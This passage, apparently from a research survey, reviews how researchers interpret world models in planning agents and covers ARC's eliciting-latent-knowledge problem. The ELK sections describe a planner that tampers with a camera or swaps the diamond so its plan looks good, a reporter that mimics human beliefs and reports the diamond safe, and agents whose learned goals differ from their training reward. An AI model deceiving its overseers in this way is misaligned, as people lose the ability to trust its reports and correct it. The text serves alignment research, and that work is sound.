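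The search in the corridor also continued past the end and relied on the value network to return 0 there. In Gomoku, the value network has to keep returning the result of the game. It can do this if the hidden state still records who won, even when the stones' positions have become unreadable. A blurry board therefore doesn't mean the planner is getting a wrong value.

### When averaging cancels errors

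Larger searches use hidden states that the model has unrolled further, so they rely on less accurate values. They nevertheless play better in the board games. Guei and colleagues explain this by the averaging in the tree search, which ranks an action by the mean value of the nodes below it. If μ is the action's true value and δᵢ is the error at node i, the mean over n nodes is

X̄ = μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

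Suppose one move is worth 0.6 and another 0.5, and each node has an independent error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. A search that evaluates one node below each move ranks the moves wrongly 36% of the time. If it averages 100 nodes below each, the ranking is wrong about once in 5,000 times.

Averaging can't remove a consistent bias. If the model overrates the second move by 0.3 at every node, that move's mean value settles at 0.8, and more simulations only concentrate the search further on the wrong move. The ranking stays correct if the model overrates both moves by 0.3.

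To test whether errors cancel in practice, the researchers averaged the predicted values over N successive steps of a game, once with unrolled hidden states and once with hidden states encoded from the real observations, and measured the gap between the two averages. In Go, the gap was much smaller for N = 15, about the depth of a tree with 400 simulations, than for single values. The pattern was similar in Gomoku, where the gap levelled off at about 0.2. In Pong, changing N made no significant difference.

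The errors in Pong must therefore point mostly in one direction, which contradicts the assumption that they average to zero. Guei and colleagues reply that the errors are at least bounded, and their Pong agent plays almost perfectly anyway. But a bounded error can still reverse the ranking of two moves, as in the example above. The mathematical argument Guei and colleagues give that the search converges on the best action as simulations increase applies only to errors that average to zero.

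The assumption is also doubtful in Go and Gomoku. The test follows one sequence of moves per game, while a search selects its own moves and returns more often to those it overrates. Its errors may therefore be biased upwards even if the network's errors average to zero over all positions. The test also can't detect the value network's mistakes about real positions, because both averages come from that same network.

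In the last experiment, the researchers varied the number of simulations and reported scores as a percentage of the score with 400. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the number reached the thousands. The researchers suggest that accumulated value errors eventually harm the search. This is plausible, but they measured the averaged errors only in Go, Gomoku and Pong, where more search did no harm.

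### What the decoder changes

All these results come from agents trained with a decoder. The comparison below uses Elo for the board games, where the agent without a decoder is fixed at 1,000, and average scores for Atari.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | 19.7 | 20.1 |

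The decoder doesn't seem to affect play consistently. The 89-point gain in Go is smaller than the variation between similar settings. Raising λ_d from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the rating from 1,131 to 919, and raising it to 1.0 brought the rating back up to 1,089. In Atari, the agents without a decoder still had the consistency loss, so only the board games allow a comparison with ordinary MuZero.

Two agents can score the same and still have very different hidden states. MuZero's loss barely constrains how the hidden state encodes a situation. The decoder loss constrains it somewhat more because it also trains the encoder and the dynamics function. In Breakout, most decoded frames were wrong when the decoder loss weight λ_d was 15 or below and much better when it was 25 or above, but the scores showed no trend. The larger weight may have changed the hidden state or just trained the decoder better.

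Guei and colleagues decoded clear boards from MuZero's hidden state, but they had trained the network to make that state readable. Ye and colleagues decoded frozen networks, so the decoder could not shape the hidden state, and without the consistency loss they could read only the current frame. Ordinary MuZero may therefore keep less of the board than Guei and colleagues found, or keep it in a form that is harder to decode.

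### Information present and information used

Suppose the corridor agent's hidden state has two numbers, the number of steps n to G and a lamp number that is 1 for on and 0 for off, and the value network computes 0.9ⁿ⁻¹. A probe can read both numbers perfectly, even though the agent uses only n. Finding out which number the agent uses requires editing the hidden state. Changing n from 2 to 1 raises the value from 0.9 to 1, while changing the lamp number has no effect.

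An edit to the hidden state needs a control, because any large enough disturbance will change what the network does. The result is more convincing if the edit produces a specific change the researcher predicted and a random edit of the same size doesn't.

Early work on game-playing agents mostly looked for the concepts represented in their networks. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) found that linear probes can read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network. Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players could learn from. Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to planning, and found evidence that a chess-playing network looks ahead to later moves. AlphaZero is given the rules of chess and has no learned dynamics function, so these methods examine its evaluation of positions instead.

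### Plans in an agent without a model

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans in an agent that has neither a separate model nor a programmed search. The agent plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. Its network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has three layers that each store 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these numbers three times before each move.

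For each square, the researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never" if the event did not occur in the rest of the episode. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Including the activations for neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network stores the information about each square at that square's position.

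Over the whole board, the probes' predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the routes matched its later moves better after each update. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. This suggests that it evaluates its plans, though the evidence consists of individual examples.

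To test whether the agent uses these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long solution. In one set, the agent had two ways to reach the boxes, and in the other, it could push a box along either of two routes. They edited the hidden state by adding the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to a square at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route, so an edit that only disrupted the agent's behavior didn't count.

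The table gives success rates in percent over 200 levels of each kind, consisting of 25 original designs and their rotations and reflections. The control used random directions of similar length.

| Edited layer | Agent's route, probe direction | Agent's route, random direction | Box's route, probe direction | Box's route, random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
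| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

Random edits succeeded surprisingly often, though their success varied widely between sets of random directions. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. But the probe directions worked much better in every case, and the decoded plans changed along with the behaviour. This is strong evidence that the network uses the routes to choose its moves.

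The routes also appeared in training around the time the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. Copies whose routes the probes could read more accurately also solved more additional levels when given five steps to think before moving.

### How the network builds its plans

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied another DRC network trained on Sokoban and found that they could read its plans without probes. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square on the board. In many channels, a high number on a square means that the agent or a box will move in a particular direction from there. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and classified 59 as path channels, which hold the plan. Of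 the other 37, some record the next move or the positions of objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

They tested the classification by erasing the memory of some channels. Before each update, they set those channels' old values to zero and let the network recompute them from the current observation and the other channels. Erasing all 59 path channels cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Path channels still mattered more when equal numbers were erased, since erasing 37 of them at random cut the share by 41.3%.

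Another test, on 10,000 moves from ordinary games, changed the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it had chosen.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that pool the next move across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that record the next move at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
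| Probe direction for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe direction for agent movement | 20.7% |

The agent-movement channels affect the choice only when the agent isn't pushing a box, but the test didn't exclude moves when it was pushing one. The probes did worse because they were trained only to predict the agent's moves, so they also gave weight to channels that predict those moves without influencing them.

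Because single channels hold the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues could read parts of the planning method from the network's weights. Suppose a box is three squares to the left of a target in an open row. In simplified form, the process works like this:

1. The encoder activates the "right" channel on the box's square and on the square just before the target.
2. Weights called plan extension kernels extend the route from both ends, one square at a time, until the two parts meet. Weaker kernels make turns, so the network prefers to continue straight.
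3. Negative numbers at walls and other obstacles stop the extension. They also spread back along a blocked route and erase it, which lets another route take over.
4. When two routes lead a box from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

To test the last step, the researchers removed the weights between the channels for "down" and "right" in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes then stayed active. The researchers also multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, and the agent, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, solved a 40 × 40 level. These tests are harder to pass than a probe because each follows from a claim about how the mechanism works. The detailed analysis covers one trained network, but the main components also appeared in four others.

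The kernels contain part of a transition model, because they encode which square a move leads to and the negative numbers mark moves that walls prevent. The network learned this from reward alone. It didn't learn to measure a route's length, although training deducts 0.1 points for every step. It tends to choose whichever route connects first, which is usually the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes. They describe the agent as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Its goal differs slightly from the reward that trained it.

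### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

In *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, Sobotka, Ijspeert and Bellegarda (2025) searched DreamerV3's network for the smallest circuit (a subset of its parameters) that can store and act on a memory. Their method learns a mask that switches parameters off while keeping performance high. Circuits with as little as 0.16% of the parameters performed the task as well as the full agent. The researchers also used the circuits to choose which parameters to change when editing the agent's behaviour, and the edits succeeded 90% of the time on average.

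This is causal evidence about memory in an agent with a learned model, but a small circuit that can do the task isn't necessarily what the full network uses. The masks also improved partly trained copies of the agent. A mask can therefore add ability that a network didn't show before, and searching for one partly trains the network. The successful edits are better evidence, since they changed the behaviour of the agent itself, but they don't show whether DreamerV3 correctly predicts the consequences of its actions.

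### Edits inside learned models

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probes and edits two models that learn to predict Atari frames. IRIS turns each frame into 16 symbols and predicts them with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates frames by removing noise. In Breakout, linear probes explained 85% of the variation in the ball's horizontal position for IRIS and 81% for DIAMOND. The same probes failed on raw pixels, so the models had made the ball's position easier to read. Probes on the models also recovered the paddle's position almost perfectly, but so did a probe on the pixels, so that result is little evidence of what the models learned.

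For the causal test, Zhang shifted the hidden states of IRIS along the probe's directions. The further the shift, the more the predictions changed, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang concludes that the model uses the information. But a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place. The Sokoban edits included both checks.

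When a model unrolls its hidden state, an edit to that state also has to persist through later steps. In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) tracked such edits in a small recurrent model of two moving objects, with no planning agent. They had already found that changing the 192-number hidden state along only four directions could alter an object's velocity and redirect the next 12 predicted steps. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of the change, measured by squared length, still lay along those four directions.

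Suppose the hidden state is a ball's position x and velocity v, and the dynamics function adds v to x at every step. Editing the state to raise v by 1 changes (x, v) by (0, 1) at first, by (1, 1) after one step and by (2, 1) after two. The share of the squared change that lies in v falls from 100% to 50% and then 20%, even though the edit is working perfectly.

Chen and Liu could follow the change by computing how the dynamics function moves the four directions at each step:

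δₖ ≈ Jₖ₋₁ … J₁ J₀ δ₀

where δ₀ is the original edit and each J is the matrix of derivatives of the dynamics function at that step. The moved directions still contained 87.8% to 98.3% of the change after 12 steps. A direction that encodes velocity at the root of a search may therefore encode something else a few steps deeper. Anyone who reads or edits the whole tree with a single set of directions would have to check that they still apply.

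The results of the edits that Francisco and colleagues made to TD-MPC2, described earlier, also depend on the choice of directions. The model responded badly after 10 and 25 steps under all seven training conditions. This could be because its dynamics were wrong or because the researchers edited and read the wrong directions.

### Present, but carried forward wrongly

In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) changed the actions instead of the hidden state. The main test used three LeWM models of Cheetah, a simulated runner. Vakalis applied different actions from the same starting point in the simulator and in the model, then compared their effects on the runner's speed after five steps. A linear probe read the speed from the hidden states. Before this, the probe had to recover the current speed and detect the real effects of the actions in hidden states encoded from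 real observations.

All three models passed both checks, yet their scores for the predicted effects were between −6.33 and −3.36, where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than predicting no effect. The hidden state as a whole moved in roughly the right direction, but the part of the movement that the probe decodes as speed was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large and was almost unrelated to the real effect. A general measure of distance between hidden states could easily have missed this.

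Even on real outcomes, the probe explained only 13% to 20% of the variation in the actions' effects. The failure also wasn't universal. Five models built on a frozen image encoder scored close to 0 on Cheetah, and on a task where a finger spins an object, only one of three LeWM models scored below 0. In every case, though, the predicted hidden states gave worse estimates of the effects than hidden states encoded from the real outcomes.

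Vakalis also found that the result of a probe on DreamerV3 depends on which part of the hidden state it reads. Probes could read the quantity from the probabilities that define the random part z at all four stages of training tested. They could not read it to the same standard from the deterministic part h, a sampled z, or both together, even with 1,024 samples. Someone who probed only h and sampled z would have concluded that the information was missing.

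*Before We Adapt* (2026) reports probing TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, for the agent's position and direction in several rooms. The type of observation the agent received affected how much the probes recovered and how well they worked from one room to another.

### Agents with and without an explicit model

The most complete account of planning in these studies is of the Sokoban network, an agent without an explicit model. Researchers have identified its plan, changed it, traced how the weights build it, and predicted what would happen when they altered those weights. Work on agents with learned models is more scattered and includes decoded pictures from MuZero, memory circuits in DreamerV3, and tests on TD-MPC2 and LeWM that mostly found faults in their predictions.

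Plans are easier to read from the hidden state in Sokoban, because the DRC network keeps a separate set of numbers for each square and the plan consists of moves between squares. An agent like TD-MPC2 has no such grid, and its useful predictions may not be in the dynamics function. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks may hold predictive information of their own and make up for poor dynamics.

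One advantage of MuZero over the Sokoban network for this kind of research is that its search algorithm is already known. In Go or Gomoku, a researcher could edit a hidden state in the search tree to represent a stone in a different place, then check whether the values and visit counts change as they would if the stone were really there. Guei and colleagues decoded the hidden states in the tree but didn't edit them, so their pictures show what a decoder can recover from those states, but not which parts of them the search depends on.

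## Judging whether an interpretation is adequate

An interpretation of a learned model translates its hidden states into terms people use, such as "the ball is moving left", and explains how the agent uses those states to act. Researchers have no common standard for when an interpretation is good enough, but they have found several ways a plausible interpretation can be wrong. Each suggests a requirement and a way to test whether an interpretation meets it.

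### Six requirements

The translation has to cover everything that affects the model's predictions. When Guei and colleagues decoded frames from their Breakout agent, the ball was missing, although the agent played too well to have lost track of it. A tester could look for such gaps by finding pairs of hidden states with the same translation and unrolling both with the same actions. If the predicted rewards or values differ, the translation is incomplete. The best evidence of coverage comes from Taufeeque and colleagues' study of a model-free Sokoban network, though 21 of the network's 96 channels still have no clear meaning.

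An interpretation also has to stay correct as the model unrolls. Chen and Liu found that a direction that encodes velocity at one step can encode something else a few steps later, so a translation fitted to encoded states may misread predicted ones. One can test for this by translating the hidden state at every depth and comparing it with the simulator's state after the same actions. A mismatch may mean that the translation is wrong or that the model predicted wrongly. Checking the translation against the model's own predicted rewards is one way to tell which. If the translated ball has passed the paddle but the model predicts no lost point, the translation is suspect. The best results are for 9 × 9 Go and Gomoku, where the boards that Guei and colleagues decoded roughly followed the real game even when the model unrolled the whole game, although their training had made those hidden states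 easier to decode.

A probe can decode a feature of the environment, such as a lamp, from an agent's hidden state even if the agent ignores that feature. An interpretation should therefore also predict how the agent's plan changes when someone edits the hidden state. Bush and colleagues showed this for an agent in Sokoban, using random edits as a control. Richens and colleagues warn that such tests can be circular, because an agent that responds sensibly to every edit must already have a causal model of its environment, so assuming sensible responses means assuming that the agent has such a model. Bush and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the responses, but their result covers only the edits they tried.

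Search also visits situations that never occur in play, such as Gomoku positions after the game is over. A tester should therefore take hidden states from search trees, or from the last candidates of a planner like CEM, and check the translation there. An impossible position has no true board to compare with, so a correct translation might be "illegal move, treated as a win for Black". The decoder used by Guei and colleagues comes closest to this, since its boards were blurry at impossible nodes. They suggest using the blur as a warning of unfamiliar hidden states and to design attacks on the agent. But a clear picture doesn't guarantee that the prediction is right, since nearly all the failing plans that Tian and colleagues examined on their door task ended in predicted states that looked real.

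An account of the dynamics function alone can't explain what the agent does. In tests by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, TD-MPC2's value and policy networks made up for poor long-range predictions, so someone who interpreted only the dynamics would have wrongly expected the agent to fail. The interpretation should therefore predict the agent's actions, and how they change when a tester removes or replaces one of the networks. Taufeeque and colleagues traced the Sokoban agent's plan to the channels that determine its next move. None of the studies of MuZero, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 described so far gives an equally complete account.

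Finally, the interpretation has to cover what the model leaves out and what it adds that isn't in the environment. LeWM sometimes predicted that a cube would move with a gripper that had missed it, and one model of Four Rooms let the agent move diagonally. A tester can find such errors by starting the model and the simulator from the same point, applying the same several action sequences to both, and comparing the effects. Any claim that something is missing from the model needs a control, because the probe may have failed to detect it. Vakalis's experiments on LeWM included such a control but covered only one quantity, the runner's speed, so this requirement is also far from met for a whole model.

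### Testing the frozen lamp

This example again uses the corridor model in which the lamp never changes. Its hidden state has one number for the cell and one for the lamp, and the interpreter has labelled both correctly. The model predicts movement and rewards correctly, and its value network learned from real returns. The table shows one test for each requirement, first in the original corridor and then in the version where the step into G gives a reward only if the lamp is on when the agent leaves B. The real lamp is on half the time, and γ is 0.9.

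| Test | Original task | Reward only with the lamp on |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage: compare hidden states with the same labels | No difference | No difference |
| Unrolling: compare the lamp label with the real lamp after one step | Wrong half the time | Wrong half the time |
| Editing: switch the lamp in A, then look one step ahead to the right | Value stays at 0.90, as it should | Value moves between 0.61 and 0.90, but should stay at 0.76 |
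| Search states: label the whole tree below A with the lamp on | The lamp is never off | The lamp is never off |
| Value network: compare its value for A with the value found one step ahead | 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.76, but 0.61 or 0.90 one step ahead |
| Omissions and inventions: compare how often the lamp changes | Never in the model, half the time in the corridor | The same |

In the original task, the editing and value tests reveal no error because the lamp makes no difference to the agent, so an interpreter who ran only those two would approve the model. The tests of the lamp itself expose the error quickly, since a real lamp would stay unchanged for ten steps only about one time in a thousand. In the second task, the value test exposes the error without any information about the real lamp, because the value network and the dynamics function are inconsistent with each other.

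The coverage test passes in both tasks because the labels are accurate. The hidden state contains a lamp, but the model predicts it incorrectly. An interpretation with only the two labels would be correct but inadequate until someone added that the lamp is frozen.

### A hidden state with no counterpart

Every test in the table also depends on someone having thought of the lamp. A label like "lamp on" fits only if something in the hidden state corresponds to it, and sometimes nothing does. For example, a deterministic model may predict the average value of a random lamp, using a hidden state halfway between "on" and "off" that corresponds to no state of the corridor. A probe that can output only "on" or "off" would be misleading either way. A person can still work out that this model has averaged the two settings, but a large model might combine thousands of quantities in ways that have no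 short description.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety research organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), analyses what could go wrong if people tried to train a network to do the translating. Its example is a vault that protects a diamond and has a camera and many controls. A predictor takes the camera's images and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. A planner searches over action sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

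A plan can look good because the diamond is safe, or because the plan replaces the diamond with a fake or tampers with the camera. To predict the video correctly in the latter cases, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, so it contains the information people need. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a network that takes the predictor's internal computation as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases they can't judge.

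Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. Christiano and colleagues describe them by treating both the predictor and a human observer as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The person's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. One reporter, the direct translator, searches those points for the diamond and converts the result into the person's terms. The other, the human simulator, ignores the predictor's variables and uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

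If the people who label the training cases make no mistakes, the two reporters give identical answers on those cases and have the same loss. If they make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces them. But when the planner finds a trick that people can't detect, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

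A probe is a simple kind of reporter. The probes discussed so far avoided this problem because a simulator supplied the true answers, including ones that a person couldn't have worked out from the images. Outside a simulator, such answers are often unavailable.

### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works however the predictor represents the world. For each fix they propose, they try to construct a case in which training could still produce the human simulator, and they reject the fix if they find one.

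The first group of fixes adds harder training cases. A person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera, and label the result. If there are a hundred possible software flaws and the operator uses one that an observer doesn't check, a reporter that imitates this observer gives wrong answers in training. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred does not, but it would still miss a trick that relies on physics unknown to people.

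AI assistants could teach people more physics first. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding an explanation people can follow. For instance, a network that predicts how proteins fold may take far less computation to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. The predictor could then stay ahead of anything people learn with a similar amount of computation.

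A more speculative fix is to search directly for the Bayes net that would let people predict best, and have them adopt it. The counterexample is ontology mismatch, where the best net has no variable for "diamond" or "robber". It might describe only atoms, or use abstractions that people lack. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy cases that fit neither description. People could then make excellent predictions with the net without knowing how to use it to answer the question about the diamond.

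The other fixes keep the training cases and penalise some property that the human simulator should have.

| What the penalty targets | Why it should favour the direct translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The translator needs only a definition for each human concept, while the simulator needs the whole human model | Translation gets more complex as the predictor grows, but the human model doesn't |
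| Computation time | The translator can reuse the predictor's work | The training cases may need little reasoning in the human model |
| Use of results that the predictor computes late | The simulator needs the finished video | Once a robber has faked the camera feed, what people will believe is predictable before the theft is |
| Compatibility with many predictors | The translator fits one predictor, while the simulator works with any that outputs a video | The simulator can check for one particular predictor and give nonsense answers with all others |
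| Inconsistent answers across cases | Imitating people one case at a time should leave odd patterns | A reporter can learn to look consistent to people |

These counterexamples vary in strength. Christiano and colleagues think a clever choice of training cases might still make the time penalty work, and they call their argument against consistency checks far from conclusive. They also don't claim that training is likely to produce the human simulator in practice. Simple training on easy questions may be enough, but nobody has an argument that guarantees this. In 2021, Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that a method exists for the worst case.

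### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, gave the problem a formal statement. They distinguish a truthful answer, which matches the environment, from an honest one, which matches the agent's own model. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if

Pr(Y = y | observations) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | observations) for every possible answer ŷ,

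where the probabilities come from the agent's model. In the original corridor, suppose an agent with the frozen-lamp model sees the lamp on in A and has to say whether it will be on after the next move. "Yes" is the honest answer, although it is true only half the time.

If an evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, training on the evaluator's feedback provably makes every sufficiently capable agent imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator is perfect during training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce an imitator. For example, an engineer might label simple programs correctly but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. On the simple programs, an agent that predicts whether code is correct would get the same feedback as one that predicts the engineer's verdict.

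Friedl and colleagues prove less than their title suggests. They rule out a guarantee for training that does not favor any one of several equally capable agents, but they do not establish how often such training fails. A method that also examines the agent's internal computation could avoid this limitation, which is the aim of the penalties in the table. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers use the same variables, so their result does not cover ontology mismatch or the half-lit lamp example.

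Most experiments have used language models, and their results are more encouraging. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appeared. Probes on the middle layers could often still recover the right answer, as *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) recounts. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred models' beliefs from many of their responses. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance, so these models' statements mostly agree with the rest of their behaviour. Neither result resolves the vault problem, in which the labels are wrong or missing for the cases that matter.

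Two newer methods try to elicit more from the model itself through training. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside a language model, instead of a separate decoder, to report on the model's internal states. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tells the model during training how good its evaluator is, then asks it at deployment to behave as if the evaluator were ideal. The second method depends on the model generalizing to an evaluator better than any used in training. Christiano and colleagues question this kind of generalization from easy cases to hard ones.

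ARC has moved from training reporters to explaining predictors. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* starts from an explanation of why a model normally predicts that the diamond stays in the vault. A program would check whether each new prediction arises for the same reason. A faked camera feed should fail this check even if the predicted video looks the same. People might not need to translate the hidden state, but they would need a precise definition of an explanation, which ARC did not have. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account from 2026, ARC has mostly put the idea on hold.

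ARC's current work tries to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights without relying on sample inputs. For simple feedforward networks, its method estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling, when accuracy is averaged over random weights. But a trained network's weights are far from random, and ARC reportedly doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of how to describe and use learned structure. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who leads ARC again, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

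A critic in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation of a model's good performance might leave out deceptive behaviour, because the deception contributes nothing to that performance. The original corridor has a harmless version of this problem, since a full explanation of the agent's rewards doesn't include the lamp. A researcher who had returned to ARC later replied in a comment that ARC had much clearer answers to most such questions in 2026 than in 2025.

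### Three strategies

People could try to understand a model by examining its internals after training, or they could build it so that its states have known meanings. They could also infer a model from the agent's choices without examining the internals.

| Strategy | What it could certify | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Reading after training | Claims about one trained network, on the inputs and edits tested | None for probes; usually little for a decoder trained with the agent |
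| Building in meaning | That a plan meets a written specification, if the model is right | None where exact rules are available; otherwise largely unmeasured |
| Recovering by queries | Transition probabilities within an error bound, if the agent is competent at the goals used | None, but many queries |

**Reading after training** works with the strongest agents available, because it doesn't restrict how they represent the world. Training a decoder alongside the agent is slightly riskier. Guei and colleagues found that a large weight on the decoder's loss occasionally caused spikes that seriously harmed both play and decoding, so they clipped the decoder's gradients.

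Critics object that the researcher usually chooses the terms into which the agent's internal states are translated. Richens and colleagues note that it can then be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or in the two together. A probe may also need retraining whenever the agent or the environment changes. Sparse autoencoders learn features without labels, so the researcher doesn't have to choose the terms in advance, but *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a DeepMind report of negative results when using them on practical tasks.

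There may also be a limit in principle to what anyone can learn by reading a network's weights. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If someone scrambled a network's weights this way, reading the finished network would be hopeless, so ARC hopes to record structure as training adds it. The Sokoban network shows that ordinary training can leave a readable plan, so reading the weights can still work, but this argument suggests that it isn't guaranteed to.

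**Building in meaning.** A program-like model of the corridor could be a few lines of code: "right" moves the agent from A to B, the step into G gives a reward of 1, and a coin flip sets the lamp at every step. The frozen lamp would be a line that copies the old setting, which anyone checking the code could see. In a symbolic model, the same facts would be written as logical rules, while an object-based model would have separate variables for the agent and the lamp.

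Some systems, such as ObjectZero, are only partly readable. ObjectZero has a separate vector for each object, but training determines what the numbers in each vector mean, so someone still has to interpret them. It roughly matched EfficientZero V2 on two robot tasks. Where exact rules exist, they are already a readable model of the environment. AlphaZero used them and matched MuZero at chess, but its policy and value networks were still opaque, so a readable model of the environment doesn't by itself explain how the agent chooses its actions.

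*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes using readable models for proofs. The approach combines a mathematical model of how the AI affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification according to the model. If the model is inaccurate, the proof may not hold in the real world. With the frozen-lamp model, a verifier could prove that a lamp that is on in A will still be on when the agent reaches B, but the real lamp would be off half the time.

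*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* identifies Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay on the limits of formal verification as the two most substantive criticisms. A commenter on the post says most of the proposals are either immature or would need AI so good that the plan would no longer matter, but expects real benefits for software security. Software suits this approach because its rules are already written down, as they are in chess.

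The British research agency ARIA funds a programme on these ideas. Its *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes a planned open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents would use to produce formally verified products. The thesis also lists as an open question how to extend the range of systems that people can model formally. That question would have to be answered before anyone could prove anything about a robot in a kitchen.

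**Recovering transition probabilities by queries.** Richens and colleagues infer transition probabilities from the agent's choices between either-or goals, without access to its weights. But the number of queries grows quickly with the number of states. Their experiment had 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 possible transitions, so asking ten questions about each takes up to 20,000 queries. An Atari game has far too many states for this method, and Richens and colleagues leave scalable versions to future work.

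The method recovers the environment's real probabilities, which may differ from those in the agent's own model. It can also miss something the agent has learned but plans with badly, which a probe might find. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure recovers the agent's own model if we assume that the agent chooses nearly optimally according to that model. Suppose the agent has the frozen-lamp model and sees that the lamp is off. Given a choice between "the lamp comes on at most r times in ten" and "the lamp comes on more than r times in ten", it picks the first even when r = 0. Its choices therefore imply a probability of 0 that the lamp comes on, and comparing this with the real probability of 50% shows that the agent's model is wrong.

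The assumption about the agent's goals is harder to check. Friedl and colleagues point out that a related theorem by Richens and Everitt takes the agent's goal as given, although training can produce an agent that has a different goal but behaves the same way during training. In the vault example, an agent meant to keep the diamond safe might instead choose whatever keeps a diamond on camera. Its choices would then reveal how likely each action is to preserve the picture, and someone who believed it was protecting the diamond would mistake those probabilities for the chance that the diamond is safe.
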